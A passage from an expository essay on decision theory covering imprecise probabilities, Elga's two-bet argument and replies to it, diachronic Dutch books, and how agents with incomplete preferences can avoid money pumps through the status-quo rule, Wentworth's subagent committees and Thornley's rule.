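Shrinking the set also allows the agent to be less cautious. A permissive agent may choose any option that is best under at least one probability in its set. If its probabilities for rain range from 0.4 to 0.6 and it has no memory, it might pay 60 cents for a rain ticket, using the highest probability, and then 60 cents for a no-rain ticket, using the lowest. This is the original Dutch book again, although a non-forcing one. If the agent shrinks its set, buying the rain ticket leaves it with only the probability 0.6. A no-rain ticket is then worth 40 cents to it, and it refuses to pay more.

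The agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains over any series of offers, without foresight, as long as the offers do not depend on its choices and it learns nothing new along the way. It always picks an option that is best under at least one remaining probability, so at least one always remains. Any probability left at the end ranks every choice the agent made at least as high as the alternative. Under that probability, no other combination of choices has a higher expected gain, so none could have paid more for certain.

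But each choice that could have gone either way also narrows the range, and after enough of them the agent will bet almost exactly like someone with a single probability. Small choices can also commit it to large ones. Suppose the stakes are 10 and 15 cents in bet 1, and $10,000 and $15,000 in bet 2. An agent that turns down bet 1 must then take bet 2 and risk $10,000 on H. The rule is stricter here than safety requires, because refusing both bets would not have missed a sure gain. Taking both would lose almost $10,000 if H were false.

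### Is a refused bet evidence?

Elga's own objection is that the agent changes its opinion without learning anything relevant. Suppose someone has no firm view about whether it will rain and could reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket. Under the shrinking rule, putting on the poncho would make them confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket would make them confident that it won't. But their choice of clothes neither affects the weather nor gives them evidence about it.

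That is a good objection if the shrinking set represents what the agent believes. The agent could avoid it by keeping two records, one for its beliefs and one for its bets. After refusing bet 1, it would still believe that the probability of H is between 0.1 and 0.8, but it would choose its next bet using only the range from 0.6 to 0.8.

This is close to a second proposal that Elga discusses, in which an agent that refuses bet 1 forms a plan to take bet 2 and then carries it out. He objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. He compares a situation in which she has refused bet 1 and now faces bet 2 with one in which bet 2 is the only bet anyone has offered her. Her beliefs about H and the amounts she can win or lose are the same in both. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to take bet 2 in the first situation and leave her free to refuse it in the second. He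 thinks that if Sally does not mind breaking a plan, a rule against doing so is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

Elga makes the same objection to judging sequences of choices as wholes, so that each refusal is permissible by itself but the pair is not. He adapts this idea from Caspar Hare and from a principle called Caprice in Weatherson's *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. The proposal involves no change of belief, because only the combination of refusals counts as irrational. Elga replies that refusing bet 2 would still complete an irrational sequence for Sally in one situation but not in the other, so the requirements of rationality would still differ between the two.

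Both of Elga's replies depend on separability, and his case is weaker here than Gustafsson's was against resolute agents with cyclic preferences. Those agents had to act against their preferences at the time, whereas Sally's beliefs do not settle whether to take bet 2, so she has to decide in some other way. If she may toss a coin, it is hard to see why she may not consult her record of refused bets, which would keep her from missing a certain $5 for no reason. Elga can still ask why she *must* consult it, but an agent can adopt this policy and avoid the missed gain whether or not rationality requires it.

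### Counting the bets already held

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* answers Elga without requiring the agent to care about bets it has refused. His agent follows the maximin rule, which picks the option whose lowest expected gain across the probabilities in the set is highest. The agent looks ahead and takes into account the bets it will already hold. If it judged each bet separately, it would refuse both, like the cautious agent. With probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, the lowest expected gains are as follows.

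| | If it takes bet 2 | If it refuses bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After taking bet 1 | +$5 | −$5 |
| After refusing bet 1 | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent foresees that if it takes bet 1, it will also take bet 2, for a sure gain of $5, and that if it refuses bet 1, it will also refuse bet 2. It therefore takes both.

Chandler proves that this agent never refuses both bets, whatever its range. Let a be its lowest probability for H. If a is above 0.4, bet 2 has a positive expected gain under every probability in the range, so an agent that had refused bet 1 would take bet 2. If a is 0.4 or less, bet 2 has an expected gain of zero or less under a, so refusing bet 1 cannot guarantee an expected gain above zero, whereas taking bet 1 guarantees at least $5 because the agent can then add bet 2. The proof assumes that the agent remembers what it did about bet 1, and is certain in advance that it will remember,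 choose rationally and keep the same opinion of H.

Chandler shows that the permissive agent may refuse both bets even if it meets all these conditions, because its rule ignores what it remembers. The maximin agent uses its memory, but only to work out what it now stands to win or lose. It would refuse bet 2 in both of Sally's situations, and takes it only when it already has bet 1 and can turn a gamble into a sure gain, so Elga's argument about Sally does not apply to it. In effect, the agent has given up the package principle and kept separability.

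In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument does not rule out the maximin rule, and credited Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. He also noted that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

A coin devised by the philosopher Roger White shows how this can happen. Someone takes a statement about which the agent knows nothing, writes the statement or its negation, whichever is true, on the heads side of a fair coin, and writes the other on the tails side. The agent cannot otherwise tell the sides apart. Before it sees how the coin has landed, its probability for heads is exactly 0.5. When it sees the statement facing up, it knows that the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. It has no idea whether the statement is true, so its probability for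 heads now runs from 0 to 1. The same happens if it sees the negation.

Suppose a ticket that pays one dollar on heads goes on sale for 40 cents after the toss. If the agent has not looked at the coin, it will buy the ticket, because its expected gain is 10 cents. If it has looked, its lowest expected gain is −40 cents, so it will refuse. Foreseeing this, it will pay someone 9 cents to hide the coin and then buy the ticket, for a total of 49 cents. It could have looked, bought the ticket anyway and saved 9 cents whatever the result. So an agent that follows the maximin rule still misses some sure gains, though not the one in Elga's example.

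Other philosophers have questioned whether the agent needs fixing. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent may reasonably refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets. Sarah Moss compares the agent's position to a moral dilemma to explain why people have conflicting intuitions about refusing both bets.

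Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats the agent's opinion as vague, so that a claim about what it should do is true if it holds under every probability in the set. Refusing both bets is a mistake under every probability from 0.1 to 0.8, but which refusal is the mistake depends on the probability. At 0.1 it is refusing bet 1, at 0.8 it is refusing bet 2, and at 0.5 it is both. This fits the case well, but may still leave an agent that has just refused bet 1 without guidance on what to do next.

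Bradley and Steele seem right that missing out on $5 does not prove an opinion irrational, particularly since Elga offers only an intuition to the contrary. But if an agent could have secured the $5 by remembering that it had refused one bet, without acting against its beliefs, it has a practical reason to remember the refusal.

### A book against changing one's mind

All these results assume that the agent learns nothing relevant between bets. Under the standard rule for learning, called conditionalising, an agent that learns E should set its degree of belief in H to its earlier conditional probability P(H given E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

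Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the barometer will fall tonight, and a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow if the barometer falls. But if the barometer does fall, the agent will lower its probability of rain to 40%. The bookmaker proceeds as follows.

1. Today, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains. If the barometer does not fall, the agent gets its 60 cents back.
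2. Also today, the bookmaker sells it a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if the barometer falls.
3. If the barometer falls, the bookmaker buys back the rain ticket for 40 cents.

| | If the barometer falls | If it does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket | −$0.20 | $0.00 |
| Barometer ticket | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The agent considers every price fair at the time, yet it loses 10 cents either way. If it were going to raise its probability of rain to 80% instead, the bookmaker would buy the rain ticket from the agent today for 60 cents and sell it back for 80 cents if the barometer fell. The bookmaker would still sell the agent the barometer ticket, and the agent would again lose 10 cents either way.

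The bookmaker therefore has to know, before the barometer moves, how the agent will change its mind. The argument applies to an agent with a settled plan for revising its beliefs, where both the agent and the bookmaker know the plan. If the agent has no such plan, the bookmaker cannot tell whether to start by selling the rain ticket or buying it, and may lose money.

An agent that knows its own plan can also look ahead and refuse to buy the rain ticket. It knows it will sell the ticket for 40 cents if the barometer falls, so buying it for 60 cents has an expected loss of 10 cents.

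Memory helps less here than it did with Elga's bets. When the bookmaker offers to buy back the ticket, the agent may remember paying 60 cents, but it now thinks the ticket is worth 40. If the bookmaker offers 41, the agent can refuse only by acting against its current opinion. If it always refused to sell for less than 60 cents, it would be betting as if it had conditionalised, whatever it now believed.

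The usual rule for an agent with a set of probabilities is to conditionalise each one separately. The cautious agent is then as safe as before. The earlier proof still applies because each bet the agent accepts after learning E has an expected gain of at least zero under every probability in its original set, conditional on E.

Learning can still lead the permissive agent into a sure loss, even if it shrinks its set of probabilities after every choice. Suppose it buys a one-dollar ticket on heads for 45 cents before it sees White's coin, and the bookmaker then offers 10 cents for the ticket. If the agent sees the statement, it may sell on the grounds that the statement is probably false and so the coin probably landed tails. If it sees the negation, it may also sell, on the grounds that the statement is probably true and so the coin probably landed tails. It loses 35 cents either way. After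 each result, its remaining probabilities justify everything it has done, but none of them would have justified selling after both results. The agent cannot detect this from a record of its bets, because it only ever sees one side of the coin. To avoid the loss, it has to decide before looking how it would bet in either case, and then keep to that decision.

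## Keeping what one has: incomplete preferences and the status quo

The least an agent can carry from its past is what it currently holds, which it can observe without keeping a list of its trades. If its preferences are incomplete but contain no cycles, it needs no other internal state to avoid a sure loss.

John Wentworth's forum post *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either one alone. If it has a pizza with one topping, it won't trade it for a pizza with only the other. Its choice between the two is therefore path-dependent, because it keeps whichever it already has. But nobody can charge it for swapping one for the other and back again, because it refuses the first swap.

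This agent has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom. It also follows the status-quo rule, which is to trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. The gap is part of its preferences, and the rule determines what it does when it prefers neither option.

### Why no utility function fits

Suppose an agent prefers A⁺ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. For example, A might be a pepperoni pizza, A⁺ the same pizza plus a penny, and B a mushroom pizza. No utility function u can represent these preferences so that X ≿ Y holds exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y).

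1. u(A) and u(B) are real numbers, so one of them is at least as large as the other.
2. It follows that A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
3. But a gap between A and B means that neither holds.

Treating gaps as ties would not save the utility function, because u(B) would then equal both u(A) and u(A⁺), although the agent prefers A⁺ to A. This conflict depends on the penny. If the four pizzas were the only options, we could give plain cheese a utility of 0, each single topping 1 and both toppings 2 without contradicting any strict preference.

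Wentworth points out that a weaker kind of utility function still exists. It gives a higher number to whatever the agent strictly prefers, but when the agent has no preference between two options, the order of their numbers means nothing. To construct one, we list the options so that each comes after everything the agent ranks below it, and then number them in order. This works for any finite set of options, provided the agent's preferences have no cycles. The pizzas could run plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both, or we could swap the middle two. Wentworth's agent would not pay to trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, but an agent that maximised the numbers from either list would pay a little to get whichever of the two came later in that list.

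### Gaps and indifference

An agent that is indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom would swap one for the other and back again, as long as the swaps were free. The economist Michael Mandler's *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009) shows that a series of trades can distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, though a single choice cannot, since the agent may take either option in both cases. An agent that freely swaps options it has not ranked might end up worse off, which never happens if it is indifferent between them.

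In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (2025), Mandler defines an agent as indifferent between two options if anything it prefers to either one it also prefers to the other, and anything it finds worse than either one it also finds worse than the other. He shows that this holds exactly when a swap between the two can never make a harmless series of trades harmful.

By this definition, the pizza agent would be indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom if the only options were plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom and a pizza with both toppings, because it ranks pepperoni and mushroom the same way against the other two. If someone can add a penny to the pepperoni pizza, the agent has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom instead, because it prefers pepperoni plus a penny to pepperoni alone but not to mushroom. So whether an agent has a gap between two options can depend on what other options exist.

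Mandler thinks true indifference is rare. In the introduction to his book *Economics without Preferences* (2025), he imagines a couple choosing a film. Each claims to be indifferent and tells the other to decide. In the standard model of consumer preferences, almost any small change would break an exact tie, so exact ties should be rare. Since people often claim to be indifferent, Mandler concludes that they usually cannot rank the options.

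Philosophers also use cases like this to attack completeness, in the small-improvement argument. Someone may be torn between A and B, and still torn between A⁺ and B, where A⁺ is A plus a penny, even though they prefer A⁺ to A. If their preferences were complete, they would be indifferent within each of the first two pairs, which would violate transitivity. Proponents conclude that completeness is false. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, replies that someone who starts by assuming completeness can use the same case to reject transitivity instead.

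Raleigh is right that the argument needs an independent reason to keep transitivity, but the agent's safety does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. As Mandler notes, we could call the agent indifferent between any options it does not rank if we accepted that indifference is not transitive. Strict preference would still be transitive, which is all the status-quo rule requires.

### Why the status-quo rule is safe

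This agent fits the formal definition of an agent with state. Its state is the option it currently holds, and its choice rule is the status-quo rule. When it accepts an offer, the new option becomes its state.

Suppose the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it never strictly prefers an option to that same option. It starts with x₀, accepts n trades and ends with xₙ.

1. It accepts only what it strictly prefers, so x₁ ≻ x₀, x₂ ≻ x₁, and so on up to xₙ ≻ xₙ₋₁.
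2. By transitivity, xₙ ≻ x₀.
3. If it accepts no trades, it still has x₀.

The agent therefore ends with what it had at the start or something better, so it cannot suffer a sure loss. Each option has to include any fees, so a mushroom pizza for a penny is a different option from a free one. The agent needs no foresight, and the result holds against any exploiter, even one who knows the agent's preferences perfectly and adjusts each offer to its last response.

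The status-quo rule protects an agent with incomplete preferences from exploitation only if those preferences are also transitive. The agent that paid 3 cents to go from A to C to B and back to A had cyclic preferences, and it too followed the rule, since it preferred each new option to the one it held.

The rule is also easier to defend than resolute choice was for agents with cyclic preferences, because the pizza agent never refuses something it prefers. The rule does violate separability, and Gustafsson could fairly ask why the agent's choice between two available pizzas should depend on which it picked up earlier. But as with Sally's second bet, nothing else settles the choice, and taking the past into account keeps the agent from losing money.

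### Souring and sweetening

Two short series of offers show what the rule can and cannot do. Let A be a pepperoni pizza, A⁺ the same pizza with an extra penny, and A⁻ the same pizza with a penny less. Let B be a mushroom pizza. The agent prefers A⁺ to A and A to A⁻, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other three. It starts with A.

Both sequences begin with someone offering the agent B in exchange for A. The second offer is A⁻ for B in the *souring sequence* and A⁺ for B in the *sweetening sequence*.

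| | Souring sequence | Sweetening sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that makes every swap its preferences permit | Ends with A⁻, a sure loss | Ends with A⁺ |
| Agent that follows the status-quo rule | Keeps A | Keeps A, a missed sure gain |

The souring sequence is the earlier non-forcing pump with the apple and the orange, and Mandler uses a version of it to explain why people stick to the status quo. The agent can lose more than a penny. If the gaps in its preferences are wide enough, an exploiter can swap its pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza less a penny, swap that for a pepperoni pizza less two pennies, and so on. An agent that follows the status-quo rule avoids these losses by refusing the first swap.

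In the sweetening sequence, the same refusal means the agent never holds B, so it can never trade B for A⁺, which it prefers to the pizza it keeps.

Knowing about both offers in advance would not help. If the agent took B, it would keep B under the status-quo rule, because it does not prefer A⁺ to B. The agent would foresee this, treat the first offer as a choice between A and B, and keep A. An agent that remembered giving up A, or that made a plan and followed it, could collect the penny, but it would need more internal state than just which pizza it currently holds.

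The missed gain can be much larger than a penny. Suppose a teacher is so torn between teaching and nursing that a $5,000 raise would not settle the choice. Suppose also that a year of nursing would qualify them for a teaching job that pays $5,000 more. If they follow the status-quo rule, they will turn down the year of nursing and miss the raise.

How often an agent misses gains in this way depends on what it can exchange for each offer. In the sweetening sequence, A⁺ is available only in exchange for B. If someone offered A⁺ for whatever the agent had, it would trade A for A⁺ directly. An agent that follows the status-quo rule never misses a sure gain if it holds one thing at a time and can accept each offer whatever it holds. To see why, suppose it ends with x but prefers some earlier offer y.

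1. When it met y, it held either x or something it ranks below x, because its holdings only ever improve.
2. By transitivity, it preferred y to what it then held, so it accepted y.
3. Everything it held afterwards was either y or something it prefers to y. This includes x, which contradicts the assumption that it prefers y to x.

Mandler claims, without imposing this condition, that an agent following the rule never ends up with something worse than it could have got by trading differently. The sweetening sequence is a counterexample to this general claim.

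### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth shows that a committee of agents, each with an ordinary utility function, can make the same choices as the pizza agent. One member likes pepperoni and the other likes mushrooms, and the committee makes a swap only if neither objects. We can give the members these utilities.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
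| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Swapping plain cheese for either topping raises both members' utilities, so they agree to it. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom would lower the pepperoni lover's utility from 2 to 1, so that member vetoes it, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse swap. An outside observer would see the committee keep whichever topping it has.

Each column in the table is one of the weaker utility functions described earlier. This suggests how to build a committee for any finite set of options, provided the agent's preferences contain no cycles. The committee has one member for every possible list of the options in which each option comes after all those the agent ranks below it. If the agent prefers X to Y, X comes after Y on every list, so the members all agree to trade Y for X.

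If the agent does not rank X and Y, some list has X later and another has Y later. To get a list with X later, we add "X is preferred to Y" to the agent's preferences. This creates a cycle only if the agent already prefers Y to X, which it does not, so we can still put the options in order. The same method gives a list with Y later. The committee therefore agrees on a swap exactly when the agent strictly prefers it.

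Usually a much smaller committee is enough. The *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of members that works. For the four pizzas it is two, because a single member would rank pepperoni against mushroom.

A third topping can raise the number to three. Suppose the agent is choosing among three pizzas with one topping each (pepperoni, mushroom or onion) and the three with two toppings, and prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and one more. The agent has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom-and-onion, so at least one committee member must rank pepperoni higher. Similarly, someone must rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-onion, and someone must rank onion above pepperoni-and-mushroom.

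If there were only two members, one of them would have to do this for two of the three pairs. If that member ranked pepperoni above mushroom-and-onion, and mushroom above pepperoni-and-onion, their preferences would form a cycle. Every member ranks mushroom-and-onion above mushroom, and pepperoni-and-onion above pepperoni, so the ranking would run from pepperoni down to mushroom-and-onion, then mushroom, then pepperoni-and-onion, and back to pepperoni. Three members are enough, one devoted to each topping. Wentworth notes that with infinitely many options, a committee may need infinitely many members.

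The cautious bettor with a set of probabilities works in much the same way, as if each probability were a committee member who vetoes any bet with an expected loss under that probability. Mandler, in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025), suggests that one person's preferences can be incomplete for a similar reason, since someone may consider several utility functions reasonable and reach no verdict when they conflict.

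Wentworth also uses committees to model other kinds of path-dependent choice. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. He treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two options that look the same from outside. Nobody can move directly from one to the other, so the person never has to rank them, and a committee can represent the missing preference. He applies the idea to markets, whose internal state is the distribution of wealth among traders, and suggests that human behaviour might approximate the choices of such a committee.

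In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth retracted his case for committees, but the mathematics still holds. It shows that a committee could make the agent's choices, just as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that some agents choose as if they maximised expected utility. It does not show that the agent contains a committee, because a single person who habitually keeps what they have would choose the same way.

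### Choices that look inconsistent

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, and by that method an agent following the status-quo rule appears to have cyclic preferences. Let P and M be a pepperoni and a mushroom pizza, and let P⁺ and M⁺ be the same pizzas, each with a penny added. Suppose an economist observes the following choices.

| The agent holds | Someone offers | The agent chooses | The economist infers |
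|---|---|---|---|
| P | M⁺ | P | P ≻ M⁺ |
| M | M⁺ | M⁺ | M⁺ ≻ M |
| M | P⁺ | M | M ≻ P⁺ |
| P | P⁺ | P⁺ | P⁺ ≻ P |

A money pump would fail against this agent, though the economist might expect it to work because the inferred preferences run in a circle. The exploiter would start by offering P for M⁺, and the agent would refuse, since it does not trade those two in either direction.

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argued on similar grounds that an agent can choose intransitively without harm. *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of his 2025 book, considers two definitions of preferences. An agent's preferences can be incomplete if they are defined as its judgements about what is better for it, and intransitive if they are defined as whatever its choices reveal. Under either definition, the agent can violate a standard axiom of rationality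 without ending up worse off.

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (2013), the philosopher Toby Handfield applies the rule to a debate about value. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels claim that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Handfield suggests that we can avoid this conclusion by allowing that some options are incommensurate, and that a rational agent may stick to the status quo to avoid choosing badly among them.

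Mandler thinks the rule also explains why people tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it (the endowment effect). Suppose someone thinks a mug is worth between $5 and $10 but cannot be more exact. Under the status-quo rule, they will buy it only for less than $5 and sell it only for more than $10. The cautious bettor had separate buying and selling prices for the same reason.

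The usual explanation for keeping what one has is loss aversion, the idea that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. Behavioural economists often model this by letting a person's preferences change with their possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that we cannot say whether a trade has made the person better or worse off if their preferences before and after it differ. If the preferences are incomplete but fixed, we can compare the person's positions before and after the trade whenever the person ranks them.

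A commenter in the forum discussion *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* doubts that gaps in people's preferences are needed to explain the effect. If people avoid trading because they might regret it, they should also turn down trades that they slightly prefer, and this alone would make their buying and selling prices differ. That is a good objection to inferring gaps from those prices. It would help to know whether the difference persists when people own nothing and have nothing to trade.

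### Preference and implementation

The psychologists Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie tested this in *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025). They divide the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how an agent should rank its options, and what they call implementation theory, which covers how it should choose when its ranking has gaps. The status-quo rule belongs to implementation theory, and they argue that the endowment effect does too. On their view, owners keep a mug because they are reluctant to make an arbitrary trade, not because they value it more highly than other people do.

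In their study, reported in full in the article's supplement, 470 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego looked at a picture of a university mug. Some imagined selling the mug, some imagined buying it, and the rest imagined choosing between the mug and some money without owning either. Each participant named one cutoff. The researchers left out six answers that were imprecise or not below $50.

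| What participants stated | Number of participants | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price at which they would sell the mug | 115 | $11.23 |
| Highest price at which they would buy it | 118 | $7.02 |
| Lowest amount they would take instead of the mug | 116 | $9.50 |
| Highest amount they would pass up for the mug | 115 | $7.36 |

Sellers asked for $4.21 more for the mug than buyers would pay, which is the ordinary endowment effect (p < .001). Choosers' answers also differed by $2.14 depending on which way round the question was asked (p = .01). Loss aversion does not obviously explain this second difference, because choosers had no mug to lose. If people had an exact value for the mug, both questions should have produced the same average figure.

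Sher and colleagues adapted their questions from a 1999 study of vague words by Bonini and colleagues. In that study, Italian participants who were asked for the smallest height that makes a man tall gave an average of 181.5 cm. Others were asked for the greatest height at which a man is not tall, and gave an average of 160.5 cm. People seem unwilling to call men between these heights either tall or not tall. Sher and colleagues think people are similarly unwilling to say they would choose the mug or the money when the amount falls in an uncertain range.

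This is decent evidence that ownership is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for gaps in people's preferences. The mugs and the money were imaginary, and someone with complete preferences who was unsure of their exact price might also answer each question cautiously. The difference was also about twice as large for trades as for choices, though this could be due to chance (p = .079), so loss aversion may still account for part of the endowment effect.

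The supplement also tests how well the status-quo rule performs when an agent holds several things and trades them one at a time. Mandler pointed out in 2005 that such an agent can miss gains. Suppose it has both A and B, and someone offers it B⁺ for A, and then A⁺ for B. It has no preference in either case, so it refuses both offers. If it had accepted both, it would have had A⁺ and B⁺, which are better than A and B respectively. As with Elga's two bets, each refusal looks reasonable alone, but together they miss a sure gain.

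Sher and colleagues consider a policy that avoids this by treating past choices as precedents. When neither its preferences nor its precedents settle a choice, the agent chooses at random. From then on, it sticks to that choice and whatever follows from it by transitivity. If it refuses to trade A for B⁺, it must treat A as at least as good as B⁺. Since it prefers A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B, it must also trade B for A⁺. The policy resembles Elga's shrinking set of probabilities, in which a refused bet also limits what the agent may do next.

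In the simulation used to compare the policies, each agent held two goods. Every good had two qualities, scored from 0 to 1, and the agents preferred one good to another only if it scored higher on both. In each of 50 rounds, an agent could trade one of its goods, picked at random, for a random new one. The simulation was run a million times, each time with two agents that followed different policies but received the same offers.

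The agent that followed precedents ended up with a better pair of goods than the status-quo agent in 0.34% of runs. In the other runs, neither agent's pair was better by their shared preferences. An agent that made every unsettled choice at random did better than the status-quo agent in 0.24% of runs and often did worse.

Missed gains were therefore very rare, but this was partly because of how the simulation worked. An agent could accept a new good whatever it held in that place, so it never had to take one good to reach another. The status-quo rule would do worse in a world with many sweetening sequences.

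Following precedents also requires a good memory. When agents had a 1% chance in each round of forgetting any given precedent, the status-quo agent sometimes did better than the one that followed precedents. At 10%, its advantage was much larger. The status-quo agent only needed to know which goods it had.

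## Remembering options given up and following a plan

The status-quo rule keeps an agent safe by making it reluctant to trade, but this reluctance also makes the agent miss the extra penny in the sweetening sequence. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a looser rule for agents with incomplete preferences. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option X must never later choose anything it ranks strictly below X. The agent can still swap options it does not rank against each other, as long as it remembers what it gave up.

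### Thornley's rule as a test on each offer

Under the formal definition, the agent's state consists of its current holding and a set G of every option it has traded away or refused. G starts empty. When someone offers the agent a trade, the agent applies the rule as follows.

- If it ranks the new option below its current holding or below anything in G, it refuses.
- If the new option passes that test and the agent prefers it to its current holding, it accepts.
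- Otherwise it may do either.

Whichever of the two options it does not take then joins G.

In the souring sequence, the agent may swap its pepperoni pizza (A) for the mushroom one (B). If it does, A joins G. When the exploiter then offers A⁻, the pepperoni pizza less a penny, the agent refuses because it prefers A to A⁻. It ends up with B, or with A if it refused the first swap, and it ranks neither below the pizza it started with.

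If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the rule always protects it from a sure loss and never makes it refuse something it prefers.

1. Suppose that nothing in G ranks above the agent's current holding x. This is true at the start, when G is empty.
2. Someone offers y, which the agent prefers to x. If anything in G ranked above y, it would also rank above x, which contradicts step 1. So y passes the test and the agent takes it.
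3. If the agent accepts an offer, its new holding ranks below neither x nor anything in G, because it passed the test. If the agent refuses an offer, step 2 shows that it did not prefer that offer to x. Either way, step 1 is still true afterwards.

The agent therefore never ends up with something it ranks below an option it gave up, including the one it started with. It does not need to know in advance which offers it will get.

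The rule also stops the cyclic pump. The agent with cyclic preferences pays a cent to trade A for C, but then refuses to trade C for B, because it gave up A and prefers A to B. It ends up with C and one cent less, an outcome it prefers to keeping A if the cent matters little enough to it.

An agent that remembered only its starting point would do equally well here, but an exploiter could still charge it to go round a second cycle of options that were all much better than A. Suppose an agent prefers D to E, E to F and F to D. If it follows Thornley's rule, it might trade A for D and D for F, but it would then refuse E because it had given up D, which it prefers to E. It would therefore pay for only one trade in the second cycle.

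The drawback of this protection is that the agent refuses B even though it prefers B to C, which is the kind of choice Gustafsson calls irrational. Step 2 of the proof relies on transitivity, so it fails for this agent. An agent whose preferences are merely incomplete never has to refuse an option it prefers in this way.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets the extra penny in the sweetening sequence. If the agent takes B, it can then trade B for A⁺, the pepperoni pizza with a penny added. But it may keep A instead. The rule allows this because A⁺ hasn't been offered yet and so isn't in G. To be sure of not missing a gain, the agent has to know that A⁺ is coming and that it can get A⁺ only if it has B. It can then count A⁺ among the options it would give up by keeping A.

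Thornley also considers problems in which an agent that turns something down must then choose between other options and cannot simply keep what it has. The rule might then forbid every option. If the agent turns down A and ranks both remaining options below A, it can take neither. An agent with foresight avoids this by keeping A. If it ranks only one of the two below A, it can take the other. By transitivity, it cannot prefer the forbidden option to the one it takes.

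### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson uses the souring sequence to work out how a careful agent should reason, though he does not base his case for completeness on it, since the exploiter may gain nothing. An agent that makes both swaps ends up with less than it could have kept, which he considers irrational. He argues that if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the choices must also have been irrational. Given separability, the second swap is a choice between two options the agent does not rank, so the first swap must be the mistake.

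This leads him to a principle of precaution, under which a step is irrational if it could lead to something worse than the alternative would, and could not lead to anything better. The agent works out what a step could lead to by considering every later choice that would not itself be irrational.

His pump consists of four offers, and the agent knows about all of them from the start. Let A⁻⁻ be A less two pennies and B⁻ be B less one penny. The agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. (Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains after a small loss on one side, it should also remain after a small loss on the other.) The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer.

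| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing could lead to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B⁻ for A | B⁻ | A | Either |
| Third: B for A | B | A or B⁻ | Accept |
| Second: A⁻⁻ for A | A⁻⁻ | B | Either |
| First: A⁻ for A | A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | Accept |

At the third offer, refusing could leave the agent with B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not get it anything better than B, so it would accept. At the first offer, refusing could leave it with A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and could not get it anything better than A⁻. It therefore accepts and pays a penny for a pizza it could have kept for free by refusing all four offers. If the agent's gap is wide enough, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds with larger payments, so that the agent pays a large sum at the start to make the exploiter go away.

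Thornley's rule blocks the fourth step. An agent that reaches the last offer has already turned down B, so it cannot take B⁻ and keeps A. Refusing B at the third offer is therefore no longer a risk, and the agent may accept or refuse it. The rule also blocks the second step, because by then the agent has turned down A⁻ and cannot take A⁻⁻. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to A or B. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and does not rank B below A⁻, so by Gustafsson's principle it should refuse to pay.

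The agent in the table pays because it cannot rule out making a bad trade later, even though the choice would be entirely its own. Gustafsson acknowledges that taking this precaution seems less plausible for an agent that is sure it would not make the bad trade, though he thinks his principle still holds. An agent that follows Thornley's rule, and knows that it will keep following it, can be sure it would not make that trade.

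### Should lost options bind an agent?

Thornley's rule violates separability, so Gustafsson has an obvious objection to it. By the second offer in the souring sequence, A is no longer available, and he thinks that having had A should make no difference to the choice between B and A⁻.

Gustafsson considers connecting the two choices by forward induction, in which the agent assumes that its past choices were rational. If trading A for B was rational, it cannot have been a step towards A⁻, because keeping A would have been better, so the agent should keep B. Thornley's rule gives the same result without this assumption, because it only requires the agent to remember what it gave up.

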